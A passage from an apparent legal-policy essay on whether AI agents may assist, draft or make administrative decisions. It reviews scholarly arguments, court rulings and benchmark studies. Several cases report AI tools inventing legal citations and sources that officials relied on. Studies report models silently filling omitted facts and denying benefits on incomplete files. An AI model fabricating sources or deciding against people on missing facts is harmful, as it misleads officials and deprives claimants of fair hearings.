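Sales draws on the legal scholars Matthew Groves and Karen Yeung for an argument about dignity. On this view, fairness consists of human responses such as empathy and open-mindedness, and the law gives effect to them. A hearing supplies information, but it also gives the person the experience of "being listened to by a fellow human being", who can acknowledge what they have been through. A machine cannot give them that, so something is lost by using one even when the outcome is the same. Sales adds that statistical models usually predict from past behaviour, so relying on them fails to treat people as able to change. He wants human decision-makers to stay involved in at least some areas, and mentions welfare and social housing, where an official's discretion can act as a safety valve.

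His point about past behaviour applies more to risk scores than to an agent that reads Ms A's own explanation, but the point about listening applies to both.

Huq answers by looking at how officials actually treat people. In a mass system such as welfare, an official may judge a claimant in minutes, discuss their failings in front of others, and take a dislike to them. Some people would rather have a machine. He suspects that the wish for a human listener is partly habit, and that our children may not find it strange to go without one. He also notes that even criminal defendants mostly exercise their rights through a lawyer, so American law gives little weight to personal participation for its own sake. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to arguing from human flaws, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations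 that comparisons between humans and machines leave out.

The caseworker example supports Huq's argument. A caseworker who spends five minutes on a finished letter has not listened to the claimant in any sense that Sales would value, so little would be lost by removing them. But this is just as much a reason to give caseworkers more time. The minister doesn't hear anyone in person either, so if dignity always required a human listener, many decisions on paper that courts have long accepted would be unfair. Most drivers probably don't want empathy about a photograph, though one who was rushing a child to hospital might.

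Cary Coglianese, an American scholar who generally supports automation, suggests that courts develop a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. A person could then listen to Ms A while a machine decided her claim. This raises the problem that the U.S. Supreme Court saw in Goldberg, where recipients could talk to a caseworker but not to the official who decided. Unless the listener can change or at least reopen the decision, they can offer her only sympathy.

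### A judge who could be in the dock

Another argument concerns criminal trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror can think "there but for the grace of God go I", which they say makes the verdict a form of self-rule. Because a machine cannot be a defendant, they think people should keep certain judgments for themselves even if machines become better at them, though they would accept robot jurors once there are robot defendants.

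Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves other goals, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from imposing on others what they would not bear themselves, good rules and outside checks might restrain a machine well enough.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument applies better to some officials than to others. A minister who cancels visas is normally a citizen with no visa to lose, and so could not have been in the visa holder's place. The people who set the rules for traffic cameras also drive, so a red-light fine has a better claim to be self-rule than one might expect. A caseworker may well need benefits one day, but that shared vulnerability can hardly influence a judgment made in five minutes. The argument is also in some tension with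 the duty of impartiality, which excludes officials who have a stake in the case at hand, because it favors deciders who could have had a stake in another case.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role reversal makes mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is discretionary, so no one has a right to it. That objection doesn't fully hold in administrative law. Ms A has no right to an exception from the agency's policy, but under British Oxygen she has a right to ask for one and to have someone with an open mind consider her request. Unlike an ordinary camera system, an agent can output an exception. Whether that counts as mercy matters less to Ms A than whether she has a real chance of getting one.

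### Someone who answers for the decision

If an official decides unlawfully, other people can question, embarrass, dismiss or even prosecute that official, but none of this works on software. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that people cannot properly review, contest or sanction government action that they cannot understand or attribute to anyone. He reads several recent U.S. Supreme Court rulings as moving power towards people and institutions the public can identify. These rulings include Trump v. Slaughter (2026), which ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President.

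These premises support only the conclusion that a person must answer for the decision, though many would infer that a person must make it. Under the Carltona rule, ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never see, and a highway authority can answer for its cameras. A minister with a hundred briefs to sign is also fully answerable to Parliament, however little thought went into each signature.

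The caseworker's signature is more troubling. It supplies a name, but the caseworker had five minutes to review the letter and may be unable to explain it. Disciplining the caseworker for missing an error would be unfair and would teach the agency nothing. The people who set the time limit and bought the agent should answer for the error, but they are usually harder for a claimant to find. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, argues that public bodies that use AI have the same duty to defend their reasoning, and that AI sometimes makes this duty harder to meet.

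The five arguments have different consequences for the three arrangements, if their premises hold:

| Argument | Duty concerned | Assist | Draft | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons need a reasoner | Giving reasons | No objection | Objection, unless the official worked out the grounds | Objection, except in simple cases with low stakes |
| Consideration cannot be handed over | Hearing; also investigating, where the law names who must be satisfied | No objection if the official reads the main points in the original | Objection if the official reads only the draft | Objection, unless the legislature allows it |
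| Being heard by a fellow human | Hearing | No objection if the official takes in the person's own account | Objection if the official never does | Objection, unless a person with power over the result listens |
| A judge who could be judged | None exactly; impartiality is closest | No objection | No objection if the official really judges | Objection |
| Someone must answer | All four | No objection | Objection if the official cannot explain the letter | Objection only if nobody answers for the system |

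### Fitting machines into existing law

Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that American administrative law could already accommodate machine learning. Galetta and Hofmann quote them in *Evolving AI-based Automation* as saying that an agency gives adequate reasons by disclosing what the algorithm optimises, how it does so and which input variables it uses. This treats the algorithm as an instrument, like a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not how it works. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese adds that due process is flexible about explanations, since police stops and the U.S. Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case typically come without any. A system that made fewer errors at lower cost would also do well on two of the three Mathews factors.

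This argument is entirely convincing for the traffic camera. It works badly for a language model, because the model was trained largely to predict text, and Ms A learns nothing about her address from that. An accuracy figure is not much better, since her case could be one of the errors. Coglianese and Lehr were writing about predictive algorithms that produced a score. An agent can also write reasons about her particular case, so their position might be easier to defend today, provided those reasons are true.

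Galetta and Hofmann reach a similarly permissive conclusion about EU law, but set stricter conditions. They argue that general information about a system cannot replace information about how it handled a particular case. The reasons for each decision should therefore state which data the system used, how it processed them and how its output influenced the result, in more detail than a human decision needs. If decisions meet this standard, they think automation can serve good administration. It can speed up decisions, and EU law treats slowness as a fault. It can also gather fuller information, and producing a draft early leaves more time for a hearing. They suggest that public bodies might sometimes even have a duty to use automation.

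They put little trust in the signature of an official who can't check the work. Most officials wouldn't have time to repeat a search of every database by hand, so their discretion may exist in name only. They also doubt that the law can separate decisions that involve discretion from those that don't, as the German Act tries to do, because programmers have to build interpretations of the law into the software. They still insist on meaningful human intervention. A record of the data would help the caseworker, who could open the one address entry the letter depends on and check it within five minutes. The record would help less in judging credibility, since it could show that the agent had read Ms A's message but not why the agent disbelieved it.

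Huq asks instead whether adding a person makes the system as a whole better. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq argues that with a right to human review, people whom the system rightly refused would appeal too, wealthier and better-informed people would probably appeal more, and reviewers would not reliably tell honest claims from false ones.

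Huq also cites evidence that human discretion can add errors and inequality. After the U.S. Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that overriding risk-scoring tools reduced accuracy. So Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

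This evidence mostly concerns predictions of whether someone will offend again. Taylor's problem was a wrong record, and Ms A's may be too. Overriding a risk score often replaces a calculation with a hunch, while a phone call about an address adds a fact, so the studies provide little evidence on whether such checks are worthwhile. They also don't show that a human must make the phone call, since an agent could do it. Huq limits his proposal to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with good historical data. That includes the caseworker's decisions but not the minister's judgments about the public interest.

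### When an unthinking signature is defensible

Pasquale and Sales both treat signing without thought as a failure. Adam Samaha, an American law professor, partly disagrees. According to the abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he describes rubber-stamping as someone with formal authority following another's view without serious second thought, and he calls the case against the practice in government "surprisingly limited". A review in Jotwell says he distinguishes actual power, which means doing the work and settling the answer, from formal authority, which means signing off. An official who delegates hands over both, while one who rubber-stamps hands over the power but keeps the authority.

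A thoughtless signature usually looks wasteful, because it adds a step and hardly any quality. Samaha thinks it can still be reasonable when officials have far more authority than they could exercise personally, or when the decisions are not important enough to deserve more attention. If the minister spent ten seconds on each of ninety routine briefs, nearly an hour would be left for each of the other ten, which is surely better than spending six minutes on every brief. A caseworker could sensibly sign routine cases just as quickly and spend half an hour on Ms A. The red-light fine is better without a signature, since a clerk who signed every notice would add cost and give a false impression of review.

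Somebody still has to choose which ten briefs deserve an hour. If an AI agent made that choice, it would face the same objection that officials faced in Davis.

Samaha's defence is also somewhat weaker when an agent does the work. A minister who stamps a civil servant's brief relies on a person who has read the submissions and could be called in to explain them, but when a caseworker stamps an agent's letter, there may be no human who has read the claimant's account. The argument from cost is unaffected, but the objections about consideration and dignity become stronger. Samaha warns that cheap machines for writing reasons make rubber-stamping "easier to hide and harder to stop". A hurried official's two lines look hurried, but an agent's letter reads as though someone had weighed every point, so neither Ms A nor a court can tell from the text whether anyone did.

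## What courts have ruled on decisions made with AI

The first important ruling on a letter that no official had read came from Australia in 2018. The case involved only a template system of the kind tax offices have used for decades, but the judges had to rule on whether a letter counts as a decision if no official reached the conclusion in it.

### An unread letter from the tax office

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office billed Joseph Pintarich, who had filed four years' tax returns late, about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer, Mr Celantano, spoke to Pintarich and agreed that he could pay a lump sum by the end of January. Celantano then keyed some details into a "template bulk issue letter", and a computer system produced and posted the letter without his seeing it. In the letter, the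 tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including an estimate of the interest. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), Pintarich argued that a letter from the tax office had already waived the interest and that the office could not decide the same request twice. All three judges read the letter much as he did, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano, the official handling the request, had never considered it on its merits. He wrongly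 believed he lacked the authority to waive so much, and he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay. Because nobody had reached a conclusion, there was no decision, and the office was free to make one later.

The majority took their test from Semunigus, a refugee case in which a tribunal member signed his decision and the applicant's adviser sent in more material later the same day. The judge had to say when a decision becomes final, and nobody doubted that the member had thought about it. Justice Kerr, dissenting in Pintarich, accepted the test as a description of how officials usually decide, but thought automation was rapidly making it "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the official acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but the letter to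 Pintarich passed because Celantano had the authority and was doing his job. In Kerr's view, Celantano was in the same position as an official who dictates a letter and signs a mistyped version without checking it.

The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters harder to rely on, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this in 2018, and now that software can write the whole letter, the majority's prediction is much harder to believe. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal because it considered the prospects of success insufficient.

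The majority's test has awkward results for an AI agent. Suppose an agent writes to Ms A that her benefit will continue, and an officer sends the letter unread. The agency could go back on that promise, as the tax office did. By the same test, if the agent's letter stops her benefit and nobody reached that conclusion, she could argue that the agency has decided nothing and still owes her the money. This would be difficult to prove, because the majority relied on Celantano's own evidence about what he had and had not considered, and an agency that wants to keep a decision is unlikely to volunteer such evidence. Statutes that treat a computer's output as an official's decision avoid the problem, and Kerr cited one on the registration of business names.

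The court also left open whether people who rely on an automated letter can hold the agency to it in some other way. The judges asked Pintarich's lawyer about contract and estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Pintarich tried to add both arguments, but the court refused because the tax office would have run its case differently if he had raised them at the start.

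### Canadian refusals prepared with a spreadsheet tool

Canada's immigration officers use a tool called Chinook, which pulls applicants' details from the department's case system into a spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusal notes. Applicants have argued in the Federal Court that refusals prepared this way were unfair.

In Haghshenas v Canada (2023), an Iranian applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had made the decision, and that no court could find it reasonable until the government explained how the software, a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, affected outcomes. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the material, but held that the court's job was to review the record and the decision, and that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".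 The court took the same approach in Mehrara v Canada (2024), under which using Chinook is not a defect in itself and a refusal is upheld or overturned according to whether its reasons address the evidence.

The standard behind these cases comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 Vavilov decision, which requires reasons to be justified, transparent and intelligible, and to address the main points the person raised. The standard is fairly effective against stock wording. If an applicant sends proof of a job and a family to return to, and the refusal gives only a standard sentence about weak ties to home, the reasons are open to challenge whether software or an officer chose the sentence.

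The approach is less effective at catching what a tool leaves out. An officer who works from extracted details may never see the one document that matters, and may write sensible reasons about everything else. The applicant can point out that the document was in the file, but courts often presume that an official considered the whole record, even if the reasons do not mention every item. Huq's use of the Tameside case would let a court ask whether the agency had checked what its tool omits. Under Haghshenas, that question is largely irrelevant. The question matters more for an AI agent, which writes a new summary each time and can answer every point it has mentioned while omitting another.

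### The arbitrator who cited cases that did not exist

The clearest ruling on delegation to a language model comes from Quebec and concerns a private arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute appoint someone to decide it instead of a court. Care providers claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for services between 2019 and 2022. The authority replied that they had missed a 90-day deadline for raising the dispute. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed with the authority and dismissed the claim after a half-day hearing in July 2025.

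The claimants' side then looked up Jeanniot's sources. He had relied only on a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, and none of them existed, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. In April 2026, in ARIHQ v Santé Québec (2026 QCCS 1360), Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled Jeanniot's award, told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days, and awarded costs.

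The judge rejected the claimants' argument that the award was contrary to public policy, because in Quebec a legal error by an arbitrator is not enough to annul an award. He accepted their other argument, that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had not followed the proper procedure. The judge reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide, so an arbitrator may take help from clerks or software but must not let either drive the decision. He inferred from the invented sources, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence, that Jeanniot had improperly delegated his function.

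Jeanniot gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he reached his own conclusion, and the case is a serious failure of checking but a doubtful example of delegation. He may still have broken the duty to give reasons, since authorities added afterwards cannot have led him to his conclusion. The judge treated the fake sources as a substantive part of the award because nothing else supported its legal analysis. He added that an award might survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI, and left later courts to decide how much is too much.

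A court reviewing a public body wouldn't need to interpret delegation so broadly, because it can usually intervene when a decision rests on a legal error. The Quebec ruling may matter more to public bodies for its implications about evidence. Judges and arbitrators normally keep their deliberations secret. Daly, writing in Administrative Law Matters, thinks that invented sources, or other signs of generative AI, may now justify lifting that secrecy and requiring decision-makers to explain how they used the tool, including the prompts they typed. That would give claimants considerably more information about how a decision was made than American courts allowed the livestock agencies in the last Morgan case.

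Daly also suggests that tribunals could give their members computers that cannot access chatbots, or an internal AI system that marks the text it generates. The second seems more useful because a reviewing court could see which paragraphs the system generated, though not whether the member had thought about them.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, the U.S. federal agency that funds historical and literary work, ended more than 1,400 grants. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had a large part in choosing them. They gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects and asked it to say yes or no, with a very short explanation, to whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The answers supplied rationales for ending grants.

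Scholarly organisations sued, and in May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled for them in American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH. The court held that the cost-cutting staff had no legal power over the grants and that the Constitution bars the government from taking a grant away because it dislikes the viewpoint it associates with the work. Neither holding depends on AI, because both would still apply if an intern had read the descriptions and written the same explanations.

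The judge's remarks about ChatGPT therefore do not set a rule on when an agency may use a language model, but they are relevant to how an agency explains its decisions. A one-line answer to a question about a project's topic cannot explain why a grant already awarded should end, and nobody asked the grantees for their side. The model answered roughly the question staff asked. An agent that had read the full application, the peer reviews and the law might have written a far better rationale, but the terminations would still have failed on both grounds.

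### A country report that nobody could find

A Moroccan woman asked for asylum in the United Kingdom with her child. She said she had escaped a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence, and her husband, a convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, refused. Its letter cited a July 2021 Country Policy and Information Note, one of the reports its officials use on conditions abroad, as evidence that Morocco sufficiently protected women in her position.

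No such note seems to have existed. According to the Law Platform, a legal news site that summarised the Guardian's report of the case in July 2026, neither public records nor the Home Office's own country information team could confirm that the document existed. The department first referred the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, to an archive that did not contain it. Later it produced an unpublished internal note, which did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for such women and recorded continuing concerns, including widespread child marriage. The judge thought the references had "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", which would be an extremely serious failing, and compared relying on them to relying on bogus evidence.

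The judge's comment on AI was a suspicion. The Home Office did not address it when journalists asked, saying instead that it assesses every claim individually using the latest evidence. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the department gave all asylum decision-makers an AI tool for searching country policy in July 2025 and one for summarising interviews in April 2026. That alone does not prove that either tool was used for this letter. The appeal was still pending when the remarks became public.

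The older duties already cover the letter's faults, whatever produced the reference. The official had not checked the central fact about Morocco, which falls under the duty to investigate. The reasons cited a source the woman could not look up, which made them almost impossible to challenge. The department had also not disclosed the internal note during the proceedings, so she could not point out that it partly supported her.

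Canada's Federal Court dealt with a similar defect in November 2026 but decided nothing about AI. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes the case of a Hungarian former police officer who had lived in Canada as a refugee since 2016. A tribunal took away his status in 2024 after the government learned that Hungary had convicted him of harassing a former partner. He said the police had invented the charges. The case depended on whether harassment counts as a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention, and to answer this the tribunal quoted a Federal Court judgment that does not exist.

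In that case, Horvath v Canada, Justice Grant sent the matter back for a new decision. He wrote that neither a forgotten citation to a real judgment nor an accurate paraphrase of established law would have troubled him, but this quotation did because it claimed to settle the pivotal question. Nobody raised AI in court. The man's own lawyer doesn't believe the tribunal used it, and thinks the member misread the large amount of case law the government had supplied. The tribunal's parent body tells its members not to use AI for their decisions. So the member may well have made the mistake without AI, and the remedy was the same as one would expect if AI had made it.

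An English court reached the opposite result five days earlier. The case, R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions, concerned a 14-year-old boy accused of committing an offence when he was 11. His solicitors asked the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, to reconsider prosecuting him. A senior prosecutor decided to continue, and her written record cited a judgment called R v J three times. The boy's lawyers received the record in October 2026 and found that the judgment did not exist, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The prosecutor said that she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that the real decision did not contain the propositions she had attributed to the invented one.

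The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but gave a "firm answer" that the false case made no difference to the outcome, and the boy lost. The judges did not mention AI, but the Guardian reported that it understood the false case had come from an AI summary in an internet search.

Courts have good reason to ask whether a mistake mattered, since otherwise every misprint would invalidate a decision. But this question favours the public body when a tool has supplied a reason that the official then repeats three times. The judges had to consider whether the prosecution was justified without R v J, which is a different question from whether this prosecutor would have continued it without that case. Nobody can answer the second question from a record that relies on the false case. The two questions are closer in Ms A's case, because a false entry about her address would be the whole basis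 for stopping her benefit.

Prosecutors have also put invented authorities into their court papers. In Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova (2026), an extradition case described in Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026), the prosecution service accepted that generative AI was the likely source and blamed its lawyer for not checking. The court upheld the extradition of both men. Because the invented authorities were in legal argument, the other side could challenge them before the court decided, whereas Ms A would not see a false entry in her file until she received the decision.

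### When the output counts as the decision

Courts in continental Europe have ruled on less dramatic systems that worked roughly as their owners intended. These courts have departed furthest from the Australian view that a decision needs a mental process.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a person known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA provided its information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the calculation, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

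The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (case C-634/21). Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, like the British article that Parliament has since replaced, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that producing a score counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the lender would not know how the score had been produced, and the company that did know would have no duty to explain it. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether a national law validly authorised the scoring.

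Article 22 applies to public bodies too, so the SCHUFA ruling could affect an agency that has an agent draft decisions and an official sign them. By any ordinary reading, an official who approves nearly every draft draws strongly on the agent's work. The agency could reply that SCHUFA involved two companies, one that held the information and another that had the power to decide, whereas a single agency has both and must explain its decisions anyway. The Court has not settled that point. If the ruling does apply, a hurried signature would not take an EU agency's decision outside Article 22, and the agency would need a law that permits the automated decision and protects the person concerned. British agencies are instead subject to the new Articles 22A to 22D, which depend on whether human involvement was meaningful.

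The Court's second ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22, February 2025), concerned what a person may find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had concluded that she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two interests.

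This right would be quite useful to Ms A. If an agency told her that it would have accepted her explanation had its records shown a new address before the date of the letter, she would know what to prove. A company can work this out for a credit score by changing one number and recalculating. An agency could do much the same with a language model by changing a fact in the file and rerunning the agent several times, since its answers may vary. That would check whether the agent's stated reasons match its behaviour, which matters because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied".

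In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled in favour of teachers in disputes over posts assigned by an algorithm. A 2015 school reform had given thousands of teachers permanent jobs, and the education ministry used the algorithm to distribute them across the country. Some were sent to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got posts they had asked for, and nobody could give them an intelligible explanation.

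In its first ruling (no. 2270, April 2019), the court welcomed automation for large, repetitive procedures but treated the program as an administrative act. Citizens and judges must therefore be able to learn who wrote it, how it decides, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. The court also wanted officials to exercise any discretion when they set the program's rules. In December (no. 8472), it was more open to automating discretionary decisions and set out three principles. People must be able to know and understand the algorithm, a human must be able to check and overrule its result, and the agency must guard against discrimination.

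The ministry could in principle disclose the written rules behind the teachers' algorithm, but a teacher could learn nothing from a language model's billions of numerical weights. An agency could publish the agent's instructions, the records it may open and its error rates, but it is unclear whether an Italian court would accept those as a substitute. The court's requirement that a human be able to overrule the result is easier to satisfy formally, but the ruling does not specify how many cases the human must actually examine.

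### Open use of a capable agent

No court appears to have ruled yet on a public body that openly used a capable AI agent to hear someone, investigate and write the decision. The closest working example is again in private arbitration. Mayer Brown reports that the American Arbitration Association, through its international division, has deployed an AI arbitrator with a defined scope, the parties' consent and mandatory human review. Consent makes this a weak precedent for government, because Ms A cannot choose another benefits agency. Some countries would not let a machine arbitrate even if the parties consented. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, for example, reserves the task for natural persons.

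Most of the cases about language models reached the courts because the error was easy to spot. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes that a judgment does not exist, but it is far harder to find out that an agent read a genuine document and gave it too little weight. Matthew Lee, a barrister, tracks confirmed and suspected AI errors and false citations in British cases. His list had 76 entries in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) and 101 by early November, according to the Guardian. He suspects there are many more, because lower courts often do not publish their decisions. The list includes mistakes by lawyers and litigants, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate for officials because nobody knows how many decisions they made with AI without incident.

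Invented citations should also become rarer. An agent with access to a legal database can look up every source before it finishes, and ordinary software can block a letter that cites a document the agency doesn't hold. Once that happens, claimants will no longer have the visible mistakes that now lead courts to suspect AI, so they will need another way to find out what the agent did.

If Ms A's agency used such an agent openly and an official signed its accurate, well-reasoned letter after one minute, the existing rulings would lead courts to apply different tests. A Canadian court following Haghshenas would ask whether the reasons answered her point about the address, and would probably uphold the decision. Under the Quebec court's reasoning, it would matter whether the official or the agent had determined the result. In the EU she could argue that the agent's draft was itself the automated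 decision. An Australian court would ask whether the official had reached a conclusion in their own mind. One minute may be enough for that, since the majority in Pintarich did not say how much thinking a mental process requires.

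## Experiments on hearing a party and investigating a case

A court reviewing a signed letter can rarely tell how carefully the official considered the claimant's side. Researchers can examine an AI agent much more closely by running the same case hundreds of times and changing one detail, such as whether a fact is in the file or how strongly the claimant objects. These tests can measure how well an agent does the tasks a duty involves, but not whether the duty requires a person to do them.

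An official or AI agent who hears a party and investigates the case has to get people to say what matters, notice when a fact is missing, and ask for it instead of guessing. It also has to combine early and late details into one account, because people often tell their stories in pieces. If someone disputes the provisional view, it should be changed in response to a good argument but not mere insistence.

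### Drawing out a person's account

The largest experiment on interviews was in recruitment. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a firm that received 70,884 job applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the agent only assisted. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, compares the 53,660 applications assigned to a human or AI interviewer without a choice. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. In the 2025 version of the study, these increases were 12%, 18% and 17%, and the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring.

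This is good evidence that an AI agent can conduct a structured interview at least as usefully as a recruiter. A benefits interview is harder in some respects. Job applicants know roughly what a recruiter wants to hear and have good reason to say it, while Ms A may not realise that it matters whom she told about her move. Claimants may also withhold information because an honest answer could cost them money. Finally, results could improve on average even if the agent poorly interviewed the few applicants with unusual stories. A hearing matters most for people like them.

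An interview also helps only those who take part. *Better Together* (2025) advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI-led interview, which combined a fixed list of questions with follow-ups that depended on the answers. Only 1,108 people, about a quarter, completed it. Some of the others would surely have skipped a human interview too. But an employer can move on to the next candidate, whereas a benefits agency with the same response rate would still have to give the other three-quarters a chance to answer, probably by phone or letter.

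### Noticing that a fact is missing

The experiment closest to an official's work, *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), concerns unemployment benefit in Colorado. Claimants there may lose their entitlement if they were dismissed for misconduct, and officials often have to make further inquiries to establish whether they were. The researchers wrote 250 questions using the state's training materials. From 56% of them, they deliberately left out facts needed for the answer, so the right response was to call the case inconclusive. They gave every system the same statutes, regulations and official guidance, and tried both a short prompt and detailed instructions on when to withhold a decision. The table gives the share of correct answers.

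| System | Complete cases, short prompt | Incomplete cases, short prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

With the short prompt, the systems held off on deciding in only 15% of incomplete cases on average. The errors often went against the claimant. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Small gaps were the hardest to notice, and Sonnet 4.5 held off in only 7% of cases missing one fact. That is worrying because a real file is more likely to lack one fact than four.

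The short prompt encouraged this failure by asking for a "clear determination". The detailed instructions told the systems to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, and GPT 5.2 did so in 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete cases fell to 68%. An agency using it with these instructions would seldom decide too early, but would leave many people waiting for money even though their files were complete.

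Afane and colleagues got a better result by splitting the work into steps. One copy of the model lists everything the law requires for a decision. Another quotes the passage in the file that meets each requirement, or marks the requirement as unaddressed. A third reviews this work and judges whether the remaining gaps could change the outcome. If they could, the system names the missing facts instead of deciding. This method was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the checking and reviewing steps, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%, so the separate reviewer seems important.

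Two rules in the method are close to the duty to investigate. The system may not treat a missing record as evidence that something did not happen, and it must flag for further inquiry any disagreement between the claimant and the employer about a decisive fact. In Ms A's case, the file has no record that she reported her move, so she would be asked about it. The models in this study are about a year old, and newer ones may need less of this scaffolding.

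### Asking the right person

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) first had models judge whether questions were ambiguous, and then put the same questions to them directly. The models often recognised the ambiguity but rarely asked for clarification. They asked even less when they had retrieved documents to work from, whether or not the question was ambiguous. That could be a serious problem for an agent in a benefits office, because it nearly always starts with a file, and even a thick file may lack the fact that decides the case.

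*LexPilot* (2026) found a similar separation in tests based on Chinese civil cases, where laypeople described their disputes incompletely. The researchers had to tell the models explicitly to ask a clarifying question, because they might otherwise go straight to a verdict. Each model had up to two attempts to ask a relevant question that the case facts could answer. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, was relatively good at spotting omissions but worse than most general models at turning them into useful questions.

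Earlier results help explain the habit. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who go to court without a lawyer, a 2025 study found that models filled in omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. Another 2025 study found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. Such training mostly rewards correct answers, so a model that stops to ask a question gets no reward.

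OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. This is quite close to what the duty to investigate requires on a sensible reading. However, the user in a benefits office is normally the official, while Ms A is the one who knows when she moved. An agency would have to let the agent contact claimants, or at least have officials pass on its questions.

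*Thomson* (2026) describes a test with incomplete legal problems, such as one about a goat that injured two farmhands, which leaves out which state's law applies and who owned the goat. The scoring penalises a model more for overlooking a missing fact than for flagging one that isn't needed. That weighting suits an investigator up to a point, but a claimant who has to answer ten unnecessary questions may give up, and long questionnaires make it harder for people who are ill or read badly to be heard.

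### Accounts that arrive in pieces

People rarely present their case in one orderly statement. Ms A might first write that she never got the letter, then mention that she had moved, and say only when asked that she had told the housing office and assumed it would pass the news on.

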